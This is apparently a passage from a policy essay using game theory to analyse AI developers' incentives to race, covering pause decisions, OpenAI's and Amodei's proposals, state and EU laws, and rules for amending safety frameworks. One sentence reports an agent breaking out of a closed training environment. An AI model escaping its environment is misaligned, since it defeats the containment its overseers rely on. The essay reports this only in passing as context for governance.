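| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 3 |
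| **A races** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and none by holding back. The same is true for B. Each company will therefore hold back if it expects the other to, but race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

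If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 4*p* points from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. A company that sees a 40% chance of the other holding back will race, even though it would prefer that neither raced.

Now suppose winning alone is more valuable, so a company that races while the other holds back scores 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the other company does, although both would still prefer 4 points each to 1 point each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone can't solve but a penalty can. If a company loses 2 points for racing, it scores 3 by racing alone and −1 if both race, so holding back is better in either case.

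Promises and reliable information about competitors may be enough to hold developers to a rule in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to be able to punish a company that races. Nobody knows which game the developers are playing, and they may disagree about it, because the scores depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Companies have sometimes slowed development on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and added safety monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%, while Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). OpenAI says it also temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an agent broke out of a closed training environment. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by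 at least six weeks, until January. It said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready.

These cases count against the simplest version of Anthropic's argument, since each company delayed without waiting for the other. The table leaves out some good reasons to hold back alone, such as the damage a company would suffer from its own accident. But these delays lasted weeks, and a company can recover from that more easily than from a year's delay.

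Anthropic's new waiting period fits the table better. Amodei recommends that no company use a much more capable model to help build later ones for the first 60 to 90 days after it appears. Anthropic will wait 14 days, though Amodei says it may lengthen the period over time. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to investor pressure. A company that asks everyone for much more restraint than it will accept alone may be hypocritical, or it may be in a stag hunt, willing to hold back longer only if the others do too.

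### OpenAI's shared limits

Both companies published proposals on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure.

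The proposal would give each company more reason to expect the others to hold back. OpenAI's earlier paper, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, called in September for common measurements and incident reports, which would help companies check on one another. If the game is a stag hunt, this might be enough to get them to hold back.

But OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. These omissions matter most if developers face a prisoner's dilemma. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the proposal gives governments no role.

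Another problem with "evolving" limits is that somebody would have to decide when to change them. Altman says the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If the developers decided whether confidence had increased, the pressure to raise each limit would be greatest just as a valuable model approached it, and every company would gain if they all agreed to raise it.

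OpenAI's essay also says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A mini-public could take up that question, but its answer would have to be binding on someone.

### Amodei's proposed legislation

Amodei wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a way to slow the most advanced development. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use. A defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. A waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it.

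This is the penalty in the payoff table. It would apply to every company under the law, so a careful developer would have less to fear from a careless one. Companies that profit from loosening the rule would also lose the power to loosen it. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, but objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to set a good example.

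Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and it leaves the hardest questions to later drafters or the agency. It would bar companies from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security", but it doesn't set those thresholds or define "corresponding". It also doesn't give a figure for how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies. An assembly could help decide how much danger the thresholds should allow, which the agency would otherwise decide.

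In September, Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power that companies use for research on more capable models. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks limits on computing power are more promising. They would be blunter but leave less to interpret, because an inspector can count a company's chips more easily than judge whether its safety has improved enough.

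Lifland's group also estimated how long the proposals would delay the full automation of AI research. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay it by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week delay in training would delay it by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain.

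The waiting period could also help the public take part, because 90 days would be long enough to reconvene an earlier assembly and ask it about the new model.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the prospects for legislation. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he has dismissed calls for regulation. Even a strict American law would not bind a developer in China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while limiting its access to chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an international agreement.

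### What the law requires in December 2026

California and the European Union already have some power to hold a developer to its own framework, and New York will soon join them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
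| Publishing a framework | Large frontier developers must publish one | Large frontier developers must publish one | Signatories give theirs to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where this is needed to manage the risks |
| Following it | Required | Required | Required of signatories |
| Changing it | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Much the same as in California | Record how and why it changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
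| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law would not have prevented most of the revisions described above. A company could loosen its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new text on 2 June and publish its reasons on 1 July. But the law makes it riskier to change a framework quietly, because it requires companies to publish their reasons and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

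The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised about 81,000 times the amount of a $1 million fine in November. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million.

Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal duties. California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks applies to the compliance framework, so breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

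A law can require developers to follow their own rules without requiring those rules to be adequate. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that outside testers consider dangerous, and another promises only that its managers will discuss the test results. The first releases one model that testers consider slightly dangerous, and pays a fine for breaking its promise. The second discusses the results for a much more dangerous model, then releases it without breaking the law. A law that enforces only what developers promise therefore gives them a reason to promise less.

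SB 53 requires developers to describe in a framework how they set their thresholds and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set the thresholds or define acceptable risk. EU law comes closer to requiring that safeguards be adequate. The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable. The signatory writes the criteria itself but must explain them to the AI Office. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

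By itself, neither kind of duty gives the public a say. A legislature could do so by adopting a risk limit that a mini-public recommended and requiring every framework to meet it. Companies could then revise their tests and safeguards as often as they liked, as long as a regulator agreed that the revisions still met the limit.

### Rules for changing the rules

The simplest protection is a notice period. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice before relaxing a requirement, it could not have changed its rule on insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model, or ask for an exception in public. With major releases about two months apart, 60 days would usually prevent a company from loosening a rule to suit a model it had just finished testing.

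Requiring notice before a rule changes is harmful when the rule is too weak, because the danger continues during the wait. A company should therefore be able to tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only slowly. Loosening might require notice, published reasons and the approval of someone who doesn't profit from the change.

Many revisions tighten a rule in some ways and loosen it in others. In October 2024, Anthropic strengthened the burden of proof for its thresholds but weakened the consequences of one of them. Drafters could count a change as loosening if it would let any model, real or hypothetical, go ahead sooner or with fewer safeguards. They could also keep the old rule in force for models already in training when a company proposes the change. The company would then be revising the rule mainly for future models, whose results it could not yet know.

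If loosening a rule is always slow, outdated restrictions may build up. An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider them. But if the rule lapses on that date, a developer that dislikes it can get rid of it by stalling the review. The old rule should therefore stay in force for a limited time after that date, and then a stricter default should apply until somebody approves a replacement. If a rule lasts 18 months and deliberation takes six, work on the next version has to begin by month 12.

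An escape clause needs similar limits. It could specify what a competitor must have done to trigger the clause, have an outside body confirm it, and restore the original rule after 30 days unless that body agrees to an extension. The developer could still respond to a real emergency, but could not suspend the rule indefinitely because of a rumour about a competitor.

The organisers could recall the mini-public that set a rule to consider changes to the amount of risk it allows. The members would know why they had chosen the old limit and could judge whether those reasons still applied. Some would have moved away or lost interest, and the rest might be too attached to their first answer, so organisers could draw new members for half of the places. Recalling the mini-public for every new test would be too slow and expensive, so an independent reviewer could sort the proposed changes and send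 the members only those that affected the level of risk.

A developer could adopt all of these procedures tomorrow and delete them the day after. If a board can change a policy without notice, it can also remove a promise to give notice. The amendment procedure therefore has to be harder to change than the rule it protects. A legislature could put that procedure into law. Until then, Anthropic could write it into its charter and give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over any change to the procedure. Because the trust has no financial stake in the company, it is the closest thing Anthropic has to a body that would refuse to release the company from its own rules, though the public does not choose its members.
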